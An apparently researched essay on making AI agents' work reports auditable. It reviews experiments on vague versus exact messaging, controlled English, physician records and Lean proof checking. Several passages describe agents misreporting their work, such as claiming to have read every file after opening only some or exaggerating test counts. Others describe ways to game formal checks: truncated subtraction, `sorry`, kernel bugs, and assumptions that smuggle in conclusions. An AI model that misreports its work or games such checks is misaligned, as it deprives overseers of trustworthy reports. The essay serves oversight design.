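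That is a reasonable argument, but they formed the hypothesis after the experiment, and the restriction excludes 30% of the rounds. Failing to report good news is also a drawback of a strict format, since a sender who has to be exact may say nothing. The experiment therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that a ban protects naive readers than to the claim that it makes readers more accurate overall.

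Practice helped receivers in both groups. With ranges, their average guess fell from 32% of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five, which was still too high. This learning depended on seeing the true number after every round. People who read agents' reports get that kind of feedback only if someone regularly checks the reports against the logs and tells them the results.

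Deversi and colleagues also warn that senders sometimes use vague messages to express real uncertainty. Requiring exact numbers from an uncertain sender would make receivers too confident. This is a reason to let an agent report a range when its evidence supports nothing narrower, and to ask for that evidence.

### Why people choose words over numbers

The disclosure game assumes that lying is impossible, but an agent filling in a form can write anything. People who can write anything often choose vague wording because it lets them mislead without saying anything plainly false. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) studied this choice in two experiments in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*.

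The researchers recruited 500 senders and 500 receivers for the online experiment. Each sender saw a box of red and blue balls and had to tell a receiver the chance of drawing a red one. About half the senders prepared both a number from 0 to 100 and one of 13 words or phrases, such as "improbable" or "almost certain". They chose which message they would rather send. The researchers paid senders for accurate guesses in some rounds and for high or low guesses in others.

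Senders preferred words in 14% of cases when their pay depended on accuracy, 35% when they earned more for high guesses, and 40% when they earned more for low ones. The average increase was 25 percentage points after statistical adjustment. In the other experiment, academic researchers described the results of research papers to government policymakers. They preferred words in 13% of cases when their pay depended on accuracy, and paying them to persuade raised this by 29 percentage points.

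The online experiment comes close to testing a ban on words, because every sender wrote a number as well as a word. The researchers measured how far each word strayed from the truth by asking senders what number they thought others would attach to it. When paid for high guesses, senders overstated the chance by more than 3 points in 49% of their word messages but only 26% of their number messages. Some of this gap is noise, since words don't match numbers neatly, but many people seem willing to exaggerate in words but not in numbers.

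The effect on the average message was much smaller. The gap between messages from senders paid for high guesses and messages from senders paid for low guesses was only 2 points wider in words than in numbers, probably because the people who did falsify numbers did so by a lot. Among the 30% of number messages with the most upward slant, the average overstatement was 39 points. A ban on words would have removed many moderate distortions and left the large ones in place, though in a form that someone could check.

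Requiring numbers would not be enough to stop evasion if the rules still allowed ranges. The other half of the senders in the online experiment chose between an exact number and a range ten points wide. They chose the range in 22% of cases when paid for accuracy, and the incentive to persuade raised this by 30 percentage points. Thaler and colleagues explain this with an example in which the true chance is 57%. A sender who writes "60 percent" has lied, but one who writes "between 55 and 65 percent" has told the truth, even though the range is centered on 60.

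The senders swayed the receivers, whose guesses were 22.7 points higher when the sender was paid for high guesses than when the sender was paid for low ones. Policymakers' estimates were 22% higher when the academic had an incentive to persuade them. The researchers told half the receivers how their sender was paid, but these receivers still corrected too little for it. Warning readers that an agent may want its work to look successful is therefore unlikely to be enough.

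### What replaces vagueness when senders can lie

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. An agent's claim to have run 43 tests is cheap talk until someone checks it against the log. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard theory of cheap talk, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, as a benchmark for language models.

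In this theory, the sender knows a value between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver's guess to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, called the bias. With a bias of 0.12, a rational sender can credibly convey only whether the value is below or above 0.26. The receiver then guesses the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.13 or 0.63. A sender whose value is exactly 0.26 would like a guess of 0.38. Both available guesses are 0.25 away from that, so this sender is indifferent between the messages. Senders with lower values prefer the lower guess, and those with higher values prefer the higher one. If the players tried to divide the values into three or more groups, some senders would gain by claiming to belong to a higher group, and receivers would stop believing them.

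A ban on ranges would therefore not make this kind of sender more informative. The sender could write "0.63" for every value above 0.26, and a rational receiver would learn only that the value is above 0.26, just as they would from a range. Requiring more precise language produces more precise information only if someone checks the claims or the sender dislikes lying.

Many people dislike lying, so experiments have to show what they do when they can't be vague. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) had pairs of participants decide whether to contribute to a joint project. Only the leader in each pair knew whether the project's value was zero, medium or high. If it was medium, each earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but a follower who held back while the leader contributed earned 100. A leader with a medium-value project therefore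 wanted the follower to think its value was high, because followers earned the most from a high-value project by contributing.

When leaders had to name a single value, they told the truth about medium projects in 28% of cases and lied in the rest, usually by calling them high (63%). Leaders in another group could also name several values or send a blank message. They called medium projects high in only 28% of cases, but they stated the exact truth no more often than the first group, also in 28%. Vague messages had replaced lies, and banning vague messages would have brought back the lies without producing more exact truths.

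Followers were not suspicious of vague messages, though they should have been, because leaders with a high-value project usually said so plainly. When the leader had contributed, followers contributed after 79% of blank messages and 87% of claims that the value was high, and the researchers found no significant difference between followers' reactions to vague messages and to this claim. With the exact language, followers paid much more attention to the messages, contributing after 84% of "high" claims and only 33% of "medium" ones, but more than a third of those "high" claims were false.

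Lying may have come more easily in this game than it would in an audit. A leader's lie could help both players, because each earned more when both contributed than when neither did. By contrast, an agent that exaggerates its work usually leaves its reader worse off.

Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023), in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, removed the other player. They asked 231 students to draw a random number from 1 to 10 and report it, and paid them half the reported number in dollars. Each student did this once with a single number and once with the option to report several. If a student reported several, a computer picked one of them at random to set the payment. A student who drew a 3 could report "3 and 10". The researchers counted this as truthful because it included the number drawn, but it raised the expected payment from $1.50 to $3.25.

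In the sessions where students were anonymous but the researchers could see the draws, 42 of 97 students lied when they had to report a single number. Of these 42, 16 reported truthfully when they could name several numbers. Each task used a new draw, so some of the 16 may have drawn a higher number and had less reason to lie. Although students lied less when they could give vague reports, the average reported number rose from 7.6 to 8.1.

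Students also used vague messages more often, and included more numbers in them, when the researchers knew their names. If agents behaved similarly, closer monitoring for lies could make their reports vaguer, which would give auditors more reason to combine checks with a restricted language.

Sun and Papadokonstantaki also cite a cheap-talk experiment in which allowing vague messages made communication more accurate, the opposite of what the disclosure model predicts. Senders knew a number from 1 to 5 and wanted the receiver to guess higher. When senders had to name one number, 51% of messages claimed 5, and only 15% of all messages were true. When they could also send a range of three numbers, the share of messages claiming 5 fell to 34%, and the average distance between the message and the true number fell from 1.52 to 1.22. Many senders with low numbers who would have claimed 5 sent "3,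 4 or 5" instead, so the remaining exact claims became more reliable.

This result differs from that of the disclosure model because senders had different alternatives to vague messages. In Munich, the rules prohibited false messages, so a sender who could not use a range had to choose between the truth and silence. In the cheap-talk experiment, senders could not stay silent but could lie, and most did.

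### When checkable lies are better than vague truths

A narrower language thus replaces vague statements with exact truths, silence or exact lies, all of which are easier to audit. Suppose an agent ran two of five checks. If it writes "I ran the important checks", the auditor has to decide what "important" means before checking the claim. If it has to fill in the number of checks it ran and enters "5", the auditor can see from the log that the number is false. If it leaves the field blank or enters "not reported", the auditor knows which item to investigate.

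But an exact lie does more damage than a vague report if nobody checks it. Suppose the agent that ran two checks reports to a naive reader. If it says "at least 2", the reader guesses 3.5, and the squared error is 2.25. If it says "5", the reader believes it, and the squared error is 9. If a ban on vague language leads such agents to either tell the truth or claim a 5, it reduces this reader's average squared error only if fewer than a quarter of them lie.

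Whether the ban helps also depends on how many lies an auditor catches and replaces with the correct number. If half the agents lie, the ban helps as long as the auditor catches more than half of the lies. If 70% lie, as leaders with medium projects did under the exact language, the auditor has to catch about 64%. These figures depend on the simple scoring rule, and a reader who would lose far more from one large error than from several small ones would need more checks.

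The prospect of an audit may not deter an agent from lying as it would an employee, but catching a lie still lets the reader correct a false number. If developers also penalize contradicted claims in training, agents may learn to lie less, or to choose silence and escape values instead. Auditors should therefore record how often each agent chooses these.

### Which assumptions apply to language models

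Whether an agent's report resembles a disclosure game or cheap talk depends largely on who fills in the form. An agent that types the test counts itself can lie about them. If the surrounding software copies the counts from the log instead, the agent can't falsify them, although it can still influence which tests run.

The assumption of naive readers probably carries over, since people read many of the reports that agents write, and even government policymakers in the experiment by Thaler and colleagues gave higher estimates when their informant had an incentive to persuade. The assumption that the sender wants a high guess is plausible for models trained on user approval, but this incentive may vary between models and tasks. The assumption that the sender knows the truth is less safe, because an agent that reports 43 passed tests may be exaggerating or may have misread its own output.

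The least certain assumption is that models are averse to lying. Much of the benefit of exact language in the human experiments came from people who would stretch the meaning of a word but not report a false number. The agents that claimed to have read every file after opening only some showed no such reluctance, unless they failed to notice that the claim was false. Studies have also found agents misleading readers with true statements in their reports, but the findings do not show whether the agents preferred this to lying, as many people do.

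Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested language models as biased senders. They gave eight models a value between 0 and 1 and a payoff rule that rewarded guesses above it, and let them write any short message. They collected 39,569 messages, and left Llama-3.3-70B out of the pooled results because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format.

With ordinary prompts, the models usually reported a single number equal to the true value plus their bias, instead of sending the vague messages that the theory predicts. For example, a model with a value of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12 would typically report 0.52. With the smallest bias, 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of this sum. With no bias, the models reported the true value. Telling them to maximize their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

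It is hard to say whether these messages were lies, because a bare "0.52" could be either a false claim about the value or the guess that the model recommends. Either way, the exaggeration gained the models nothing. The researchers had fitted the receiver, a statistical procedure, to many pairs of messages and true values, so it subtracted the bias.

Some models could use ranges when the researchers told them how many groups the best cheap-talk strategy would use. With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while the four models without extended reasoning never did. But the hint lowered the models' own payoff in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, because the statistical receiver could not be fooled and vagueness only made its guesses less accurate.

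The same part of the study gives a reason to restrict formats whether or not models are honest. GPT-5.5's answers varied between ranges, labels such as "Interval 7" and plain numbers. The researchers' original program took the first number from each message, so it treated the 7 in a label and the 0.51 at the start of a range as points on the same scale. It gave one set of GPT-5.5's messages a score of 0.17, on a measure where 1 means that the messages reveal everything, while the corrected program gave the same set 0.54. The researchers found the error by examining the messages, but a field that accepted only one type of answer would have prevented it.

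Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that "nothing here shows what these models would do where vagueness pays". To find out, researchers would have to have models report to a reader who takes ranges at face value, then forbid ranges and count how often the models switch to giving the true number, saying nothing or giving a false number.

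## Controlled English and standard forms in human work

Most messages in disclosure games are numbers or short ranges, so the games show little about how well people understand a longer report in restricted language. An auditor has to understand a claim before checking it. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested controlled languages on engineering students, aircraft mechanics and other readers. Researchers can test standard forms in hospitals, where observers can compare what physicians record with what they do.

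### Rules for aircraft mechanics

Many aircraft mechanics read manuals in a second language. AeroSafety World's *Simplifying the Technicalities* (2007) retells an anecdote about a technician who read that a bulletin "proscribed" a procedure, took the word to mean "prescribed", and did the forbidden work. In the late 1970s, European airlines asked manufacturers to develop a simpler English for maintenance documents, which became Simplified Technical English. Its maintenance group, STEMG, published the current edition in January 2025. STEMG's *About ASD-STE100* lists 53 writing rules and about 900 approved words. The examples below come from an earlier edition.

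| Ordinary wording | Simplified Technical English | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn off the power." | "Stop the power supply." | "Turn" means only to move something around its axis |
| "The test can be continued by the operator." | "Continue the test." | Use the active voice |
| "Rotary switch to INPUT." | "Set the rotary switch to INPUT." | Keep the verb, so the reader knows what to do |
| "Extreme cleanliness of oxygen tubes is imperative." | "Make sure that the oxygen tubes are fully clean", and then the danger of an explosion | Be specific in a warning |

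Some of these rules would help an auditor. For example, an agent that has to use the active voice must state who ran a test. But the approved sentences can still be vague. "Fully clean" does not specify how clean the tubes must be or how the mechanic should check them. Similarly, "I made sure that the code is correct" would not tell an auditor what counts as correct or how the agent checked the code.

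Companies can also add their own technical nouns and verbs, which can bring the vocabulary to many thousands of words. Boeing's checking software flags unapproved words and broken rules, but the writer still has to decide whether the sentence makes sense.

### English that a program can translate into logic

Attempto Controlled English goes further and gives every permitted sentence a single interpretation. Fuchs and Schwitter, in *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)*, use the example "The customer enters a card with a code." In ordinary English, the code could be on the card, or the customer could be using it to enter the card. Attempto always attaches "with a code" to "enters", and its software shows the writer a paraphrase that marks this reading. A writer who means that the code is on the card has to write "a card that carries a code". Attempto also fixes the meaning of "or", which always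 allows both options to be true, and "either ... or", which allows only one.

Kuhn (2009), in *How Controlled English can Improve Semantic Wikis*, gives the logical translation of "Every person who writes a book is an author":

```
∀x ∀y (person(x) ∧ write(x, y) ∧ book(y) → author(x))
```

For any x and y, if x is a person, y is a book and x writes y, then x is an author. A program can check such sentences for contradictions or work out what follows from them. However, Kuhn notes in his survey that many conclusions, including some drawn from sentences with plurals, depend on extra assumptions that the language does not supply.

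This precision limits what a writer can report. The version Fuchs and Schwitter describe allows only third-person, present-tense verbs, so an agent could not write "I ran the tests". It also bans words such as "might" and "probable", because the designers thought they showed that the writer did not clearly understand the situation. An agent may need to report that it lacks a clear understanding. Later versions allow verbs such as "might".

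### Checking sentences against pictures

In *How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages*, Kuhn (2009) tested whether untrained people understand Attempto, using a task that resembles an audit. Participants looked at a picture of a small world and decided whether statements about it were true. Symbols stood for individuals and arrows for relations, such as one person seeing another, and a legend explained both. The picture showed everything in that world, so if no arrow ran from Mary to Tom, Mary did not see Tom.

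Kuhn used pictures to avoid a weakness in an earlier test of Rabbit, another controlled language. In that test, people read a sentence and chose the correct paraphrase from four in ordinary English. They could succeed by matching similar words, or by misreading the sentence and the paraphrase in the same way.

Kuhn recruited 15 people who were not experts in formal languages and gave them four pictures with ten statements each. They had five minutes per picture to mark the statements "true", "false" or "don't know". He explained nothing about Attempto except that "something" could refer to a person or an object. The first picture contained no relations, and the second introduced them. The third had more complex statements, such as limits on how many things someone could be related to, and the fourth had only statements about relations.

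Participants decided on "true" or "false" in 93% of cases and took an average of 21 seconds per statement. They were correct in 85% of these decisions, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They therefore judged about 79% of all statements correctly and 14% incorrectly, and did not decide on the rest. At this speed, checking a 30-sentence report would take about ten minutes, though a log is usually much harder to search than a picture.

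The mistakes were concentrated in a few statements. Participants gave more wrong answers than right ones for five of the 40, and Kuhn regards four of these as special cases. Without those four, 92% of participants' decisions were correct.

One of the four was a true statement with "or" that many participants called false. Kuhn's explanation is that they rejected it because "and" would have described the situation more accurately. Nearly everyone correctly judged another "or" statement, for which "and" would have been false. If participants had taken "or" to mean "one but not both", they should have misjudged that statement too.

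Another was a conditional with a false condition. In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, but people without training in logic don't expect this. The remaining two involved "nothing but". Someone who sees nothing but presents may see no presents at all, but people tend to assume there is at least one.

All three patterns could come up in an agent's report:

| Sentence | Situation in which it is true | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
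|---|---|---|
| "The agent ran the unit tests or the database tests." | The agent ran both | The agent ran only one of them |
| "If the database is running then the 2 tests pass." | The database is not running | The agent has seen the 2 tests pass |
| "The agent ran nothing but passing tests." | The agent ran no tests | At least one test ran and passed |

Kuhn's participants could see the facts, so when they misread "or" or the conditional, they rejected true statements. Someone who reads a report without the log could make the same mistake and come to believe something the agent never claimed.

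A language's definition can settle what a sentence means, but readers still interpret it by their own habits. Attempto looks like ordinary English, so people expect the writer to make the strongest true statement they can, as a helpful speaker would. Kuhn expects the same mistakes in any other language, and people make the "nothing but" mistake in OWL, a formal language for describing categories and relations. A designer could avoid some of these mistakes by banning "nothing but" and requiring a count, since few readers would misunderstand "The agent ran 0 tests".

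Writers also make mistakes with Attempto. In two small tests of a shared website, Kuhn asked volunteers to write facts in the language. In the second test, six students wrote 113 sentences, and 23 of them began with "a" where the writer had probably meant "every". For example, "a student studies at a university" is true in Attempto if even one student does. Participants could edit each other's sentences, but in the first test nobody corrected any of the nine such mistakes. Kuhn then changed the software to ask writers of such sentences whether they meant "every".

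The picture experiment shows that people can understand most Attempto sentences without training. It had no group that read ordinary English, so it does not show that people understand Attempto better. Participants also judged only the statements they were shown, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice something missing from a description.

### Who benefits from simplified English

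Several experiments have compared simplified English with ordinary technical writing. *Issues in Conducting Empirical Evaluations of Controlled Languages* (Holmback, Shubert and Spyridakis, 1996) describes one in which 130 engineering students each read a real Boeing maintenance procedure. Boeing had begun distributing manuals in Simplified English in 1990, so the researchers could use an older and a newer version of each of two procedures. The students answered 20 questions and said where in the document they had found each answer.

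Students who read the simplified version of the more complicated procedure understood significantly more and found more of the relevant passages. The researchers found no significant difference for the easier procedure. Simplified English did not save time. Non-native speakers gained the most, although the groups were too unequal in size for a statistical comparison.

Chervak, Drury and Ouellette (1996), in *Simplified English for aircraft workcards*, similarly found that Simplified English improved comprehension among 175 working technicians, particularly on difficult workcards and for non-native speakers. However, Holmback and colleagues point out that very few non-native speakers took part. The experiment also found no effect from revising the cards' standard layout.

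Two studies of non-native speakers alone found no significant benefit, although the results above suggest that such studies should find a larger one. *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension* (Eckert, 1997) tested 148 students, mechanics and instructors from aviation schools in Mexico. *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures* (Stewart, 1998) tested 41 technical students from 21 countries at a school in Canada. Comprehension was somewhat better with simplified English in both studies. Stewart's results also suggested that weaker readers benefited more, but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

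A larger study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, covering 941 maintenance workers in Asia, Europe, Latin America and the United States, also raised doubts. AeroSafety World reports that the researchers were surprised that simplified English "had no consistent effect" among non-native speakers outside the United States. Only translation into the reader's own language consistently helped, and it worked just as well with the technical terms left in English. Drury and Ma (2005), in *Language error in aviation maintenance*, found that a Chinese translation made workers in Chinese-speaking countries about 10% faster. Workers tended to keep their accuracy constant and adjust their speed, so a test that measures only accuracy could miss a benefit.

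*To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) reviewed five experiments on simplified English. Only two found a significant overall improvement, which in both cases came from the harder documents. None found that people read faster. A later test of a controlled language for crisis management showed no significant overall benefit.

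Evidence on practical work is mixed. In *Effects of job instruction on maintenance task performance* (2002), people working on a small engine made fewer errors with simplified English than with the original instructions, but more errors with a hybrid version. Jahchan and colleagues list an earlier thesis on carrying out a maintenance procedure among the studies without a significant result.

Controlled English is therefore most likely to help with long, complicated reports and with readers who struggle with English. A fluent developer reading five sentences about a bug might gain little. Holmback and colleagues compared simplified English with typical manuals, not with the best technical writing, so the benefit over good ordinary prose could be smaller. If a reader's first language isn't English, an AI model can easily write the report in the reader's own language, which may help more than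 simpler English would.

### Which rules make a difference

A controlled language combines dozens of rules, and most experiments test them all at once. *User-Centered Approach to Designing and Evaluating Controlled Languages in the Nuclear Industry* (Martel, Arguel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten rules separately on 89 fluent French speakers, including 55 nuclear engineers. Participants memorized three digits, read an instruction, judged a statement about it and then recalled the digits. The memory task was meant to make them rely more on the wording and less on what they already knew. Half the instructions came from nuclear procedures, and the other half had the same structure but were about cooking.

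Three rules improved accuracy for everyone: avoid negation, write quantities as numerals, and use a standard phrase such as "5 or more". Limiting sentences to 25 words made no significant difference to accuracy. A rule requiring explicit "if" and "otherwise" helped only with the cooking instructions. The researchers think the engineers could resolve ambiguous conditions in nuclear texts from their knowledge of the subject. An expert auditor might do the same with an agent's report and not notice that it has a second meaning.

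The study used only about two instructions per rule from each subject, and 41 participants left before the half that contained the rules on numerals and "or more". The study is therefore weak evidence against the rules that showed no effect. Those rules may have needed better test sentences.

Two of the successful rules could cause problems in an audit. The first is the rule against negation. An auditor needs negative statements such as "I did not test how the program saves orders", and agents already rarely make them. The rule could make them even rarer unless the language offers a positive way to report the same thing, such as "Pytest skipped 2 tests". The second rule concerns the phrase "2 or more", which is easy to understand but is also the kind of open-ended range that senders in disclosure games use to mislead naive receivers.

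Restriction can also remove words that help the reader. Airbus cockpits use short coded messages, partly because the screens were small. In *Towards a More Natural Controlled Language in Future Airbus Cockpits*, Jahchan, Condamines and colleagues (2021) had 72 people read everyday messages in this style, such as "bus stop available", or as fuller sentences with words like "there is". They then decided whether a picture matched the message. The median response took 1.94 seconds after fuller sentences and 2.03 seconds after coded ones, a small but significant difference. The number of errors did not differ significantly. Leaving grammatical words out of an agent's report may therefore gain nothing if people are going to read it.

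The writers in all of these language studies were cooperative. Boeing's technical writers wanted mechanics to do the job correctly, and Kuhn wrote his statements to test understanding. The results therefore show how well a restricted language prevents accidental misunderstanding, but they provide almost no evidence about writers who want to look more thorough than they were.

### Physicians' records compared with what they did

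Physicians have a reason to look thorough in medical records, because in 1995 the US agency that runs Medicare introduced policies that tied payment to documentation. Two parts of an emergency physician's record work much like a form. The review of systems lists the body systems, such as the heart or the skin, that the physician asked about, and the physical examination lists those the physician examined. Electronic records often fill in text for both automatically.

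*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared these entries with what happened in the room. Trained observers followed nine resident physicians, who were licensed but still in specialist training, through 180 consultations at two hospitals. They recorded the conversations and noted each step of the examination on a checklist. The researchers had told the physicians it was a study of how they used their time, to keep them from changing their behavior.

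When a symptom could belong to several body systems, the researchers favored the physicians by choosing the system that made the conversation look as broad as possible and the written record as narrow as possible. Even so, the recordings confirmed only 755 of the 1,961 systems in the reviews, or 38.5%. The typical record covered 14 systems, while the typical conversation covered five.

A single sentence accounted for much of this gap. In 97 of 177 records, the physician wrote that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have asked about all 14. An agent could make the same kind of claim by writing "all other checks passed". But banning such sentences would not be enough. When the researchers ignored them and counted only the systems that physicians listed directly, the recordings still confirmed just 54.2% of those systems. Physicians who listed every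 system directly discussed a median of four, compared with five for those who used the general sentence.

For the physical examination, the researchers separated entries that an observer could check from those that no one could. "Lungs clear to auscultation" implies that the physician used a stethoscope, which an observer can see, but "respirations unlabored" does not imply any particular action. About 16% of the 1,701 systems contained only entries that no one could check. Observers confirmed 760 of the other 1,429, or 53.2%. A designer of a reporting language for agents could apply the same test and permit only verbs that correspond to an event in the log.

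Unconfirmed entries were much more common in parts of the examination that had little to do with the patient's complaint. The table gives the number of recorded examinations that observers could not confirm:

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitourinary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
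| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

For patients with abdominal complaints, about 5% of the most relevant entries were unconfirmed, compared with 82% of the ear, nose and throat entries. An auditor who checked only the most relevant entries might wrongly trust the rest of the record. When agents fill in a long form, auditors should therefore check some of the fields that the agent had the least reason to work on. A shorter form might also reduce the number of fields that agents fill in without doing the work.

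An unconfirmed entry may still be true. Observers could have missed a quick examination or a visit made when they were not following the physician. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates. The sample was also small and came from a single training program. Twelve physicians took part, but three withdrew their data over privacy concerns after learning the study's real purpose.

The study shows that people can fill in a detailed standard record with many claims that direct observation doesn't support. It can't show that the forms caused the inaccuracies, because it had no comparison group that wrote notes freely and the researchers could not separate the effects of templates, checkboxes and copied text from those of workload or payment rules. Berdahl and colleagues recommend that insurers stop rewarding long documentation. Developers who train agents to fill in forms could create a similar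 incentive if they reward complete forms without checking the entries.

In a later opinion paper, *Study design and ethical considerations related to using direct observation* (2020), Berdahl and Schriger argue that some research on physicians' behavior should not rely on the physicians' own documentation. Direct observation is labor-intensive in a hospital, where observers had to shadow each physician for four to eight hours at a time. Logging an AI agent's commands takes much less work.

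## Formal languages and claims a machine can check

A mathematical proof contains the evidence for its conclusion, unlike a medical record, whose entries observers had to check by following physicians around. If an AI model writes both the conclusion and the proof in a formal language, a program can check every step without any information about how the model works or whether it is honest.

### How a proof assistant works

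A proof assistant is software that checks proofs down to the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Its main library, mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*), and authors can cite any of them in new proofs.

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. De Moura's slides *Lean* include a small example:

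```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. The second line states that 3 is odd. The part after `:=` proves it by supplying 1 for k and having Lean confirm that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If the author supplies 2 instead, Lean rejects the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

People writing longer proofs use tactics, which are programs that fill in steps. Everything a tactic produces has to pass the kernel, a small program that only checks proofs. Bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the system's soundness, as the Lean Language Reference explains. An auditor likewise doesn't have to trust an AI model that writes a proof, as long as the kernel works.

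When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Checking a form's format establishes much less. But the kernel can't check whether the statement means what a reader thinks it means, or whether the author has proved everything an accompanying paper claims.

### Checked theorems with the wrong meaning

Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and include no negative numbers. Subtraction still has to return a natural number, so Lean returns 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative. The kernel accepts this:

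```
example : (2 : Nat) - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

Suppose a developer wants proof that an agent reports its tests accurately. The developer defines the discrepancy as the number of tests in the log minus the number in the report, and requires a proof that it equals 0. If the definition uses natural numbers, with subtraction that gives 0 whenever the result would be negative, an agent that ran 2 tests and reported 5 can prove this, because 2 − 5 is 0. The proof establishes only that the agent reported at least as many tests as it ran, so any exaggerated count would pass, even though the theorem looks like a statement that the two counts match. Using integers, which include negative numbers, would fix the definition.

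Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same trick to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He replaced the exact equality with a truncated difference, which let the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for every even number from 6 up. For 20, their sum falls short by 14, but the truncated difference is 0. All six kernel checks accepted the theorem. Exact arithmetic showed that the pair was wrong for 999,997 of the 999,998 numbers he tried.

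Other mistakes make a statement false. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version that uses natural numbers without excluding 0. It compiles as a statement, but 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it, so nobody can prove it.

The author tends to notice a mistake of this sort, because attempts at a proof keep failing. If a mistake instead makes the statement too easy to prove, the proof succeeds and nothing draws attention to the error.

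A single sentence can lead to both sorts of mistake. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A correct translation requires one point where the function is at least as large as at every other point in the set. If the translator reverses the order of the quantifiers, the theorem requires only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same. Another translation omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the theorem false. The English sentence omits this condition too, so a faithful translator has to add it.

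### How often models mistranslate statements

In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of one system's translations changed the meaning of the original. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 university-level statements. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models from different families judged it faithful. An agent with access to Lean and other tools produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of its translations met the full standard.

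The judges could have been too strict, so the researchers had newer models review the translations that compiled but failed the test of meaning. For six of the seven systems without tools, 78% to 100% of these were real errors. When the researchers tested the agent with different combinations of tools, feedback from Lean accounted for most of the increase in translations that compiled, but nearly half of these additional translations failed the test of meaning. An agent that keeps revising until its code compiles can easily produce a valid statement whose meaning differs from the original.

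Newer models are much better at this translation, though still imperfect. One of the judges, GPT-5.2, accepted 83% of the statements translated by both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own translations made without tools.

*FormaTheoria* (2026), a system that builds large Lean libraries from published mathematics, has a separate model compare each translation with its source. The reviewing model's instructions include checking whether the translator has moved part of a theorem's conclusion into its assumptions. An agent could do the same with a claim about software, for example by assuming that a program saves each order once in order to prove that it does.

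### The axioms and the checker

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms. An author can add more, or write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean's editor puts two blue check marks next to a theorem once the kernel accepts it, but these appear even if the theorem depends on an earlier one with a `sorry` in it. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including such gaps.

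In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits presents a short "proof" that got the blue check marks. It relied on a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For one extreme input, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, while its compiled version gave the entire original. Together, the two results "proved" that an empty text was not empty, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. But the axiom list had a fourth entry, which showed that the proof relied on compiled code. As with the exit code that did not show two skipped tests, the auditor had to look at the more detailed output.

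The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple sequence of numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the false proof exploited a different bug in each program. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

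Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies, in effect, that a second checker still helps because the false proof needed two separate bugs. The latest version of Nanoda had already fixed its bug, so an auditor who kept both programs up to date would have been better protected. Lean has since added four more kernels. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent under close human supervision.

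The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. It recommends the comparator tool, which requires someone the auditor trusts to write the statement to be proved in a separate file. Comparator checks that the AI's proof is of exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the chosen kernels, so the AI can't substitute an easier claim unnoticed. The trusted author could still get the statement wrong.

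### Proofs too long for anyone to read

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of mathlib. No person could review that much code, but people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, and comparator confirmed that the agents had proved that statement. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, and nanoda also accepted it.

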